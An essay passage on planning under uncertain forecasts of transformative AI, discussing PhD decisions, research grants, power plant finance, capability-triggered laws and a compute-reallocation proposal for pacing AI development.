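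In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, Isola (2026) encourages students to start a PhD anyway. He argues that a doctoral student's job is to look for the frontier of knowledge, and that if the frontier moves, the student can move with it. He tells a student working on cancer diagnosis, who has heard that AI will cure cancer in some number of years, that it might take ten times as long. His argument is strongest for a doctorate that is useful along the way, because a student who publishes useful work every year loses much less if transformative AI arrives early than one who gains nothing until graduation.

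For a three-year research grant, the chances of finishing in time are 92, 93 and 50 percent for the same three dates. A foundation that is unsure about 2029 can ask for useful results after the first year and pay for the rest in stages, which has little downside if the date turns out to be 2050. It also has to judge whether the results will apply to the AI that exists by then. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years ago, so a project designed around the details of today's models could finish well before transformative AI and still be irrelevant to it.

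A power plant doesn't become worthless when transformative AI arrives, and AI may even raise the price of its electricity. Suppose the plant takes three years to build and its owner has 15 years to repay the loans. The debt is repaid by 2044, before transformative AI arrives under a forecast of 2050 or 2055. The owner has more reason to care how many chips AI companies will run in the 2030s, and a forecast of transformative AI is only indirect evidence of that. If AI companies stopped growing in 2030, the plant might lose money even if transformative AI arrived in 2050 as forecast.

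The date matters for a law mainly because it affects who will be in office when transformative AI arrives. Under the constant-chance assumption, a median of 2050 or 2055 leaves only about a 5 percent chance of transformative AI by the end of 2028, so an American legislator could expect a later administration to deal with most of the problem. With a median of 2029, the chance is 37 percent, and a bill that takes two years to pass may come too late. Legislators can make a law depend less on the date by tying it to what AI can do. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling when developers may build AI above a specified level of capability. Such a law takes effect when the capability arrives, so legislators need a forecast only to judge how soon to pass it.

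### When policy changes the date

A law that slows AI would also change the date forecasters are trying to predict, and they usually assume that no such law will pass. Lifland and colleagues make this assumption in their November forecast of automated AI research in 2027, but in the same post they call for an urgent pause. If they persuade enough people, nobody will be able to tell whether their forecast was right.

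AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation and not a prediction, shows most clearly how much policy might change the date. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040. That delay is twice the gap between 2050 and 2055, and it comes entirely from government decisions. Thomas Larsen, who works on the group's proposals, described the aim in Axios' *First look* (2026) as spreading the development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

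*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) makes a smaller proposal. AI companies would log every job their chips run, classify the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent audit. They would then limit work on more capable AI to 15 percent of their compute and use the rest for customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay the rapid acceleration of AI by a year.

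In Larsen and Dean's example disclosure, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research. A cut to 15 percent would reduce that compute by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's total compute grows threefold a year, as OpenAI reported its own did from 2023 to 2025, capabilities research would have as much compute as before in about 16 months, so a delay of about a year is plausible. Because the cap covers the chips that run AI researchers as well as those that run experiments, a company couldn't get around it by replacing experiments with AI labour, though it could still hire more people. The harder problem is deciding what counts as capabilities research, which Larsen and Dean admit they can't define crisply.

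The proposal would affect the date much more than it would affect the power plant. Companies would keep their chips running and use more of them to serve customers, so demand for electricity would not necessarily fall.

Most people making plans need a date that allows for the chance of a slowdown, and they have to work it out themselves. Suppose the median is 2030 if nobody intervenes and 2040 if governments do, and a student thinks intervention is 30 percent likely. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant in each case, the student's overall median is the middle of 2032. An eight-year project then has a 38 percent chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives, compared with 25 percent if intervention is ruled out, and has to be worth 2.7 times the immediate alternative instead of four times. Someone campaigning for the intervention should still use 2030, because that is the median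 if the campaign fails.

If policy can move the date, people also have to decide which date they want. In a working paper on the best time to develop superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of particular people, such as those alive today, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many settings of his models, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Bostrom and Jurkovic could agree on every probability in the 2027 forecast and still want different laws, because Bostrom counts the harm that waiting does to people who would die before the technology arrived.
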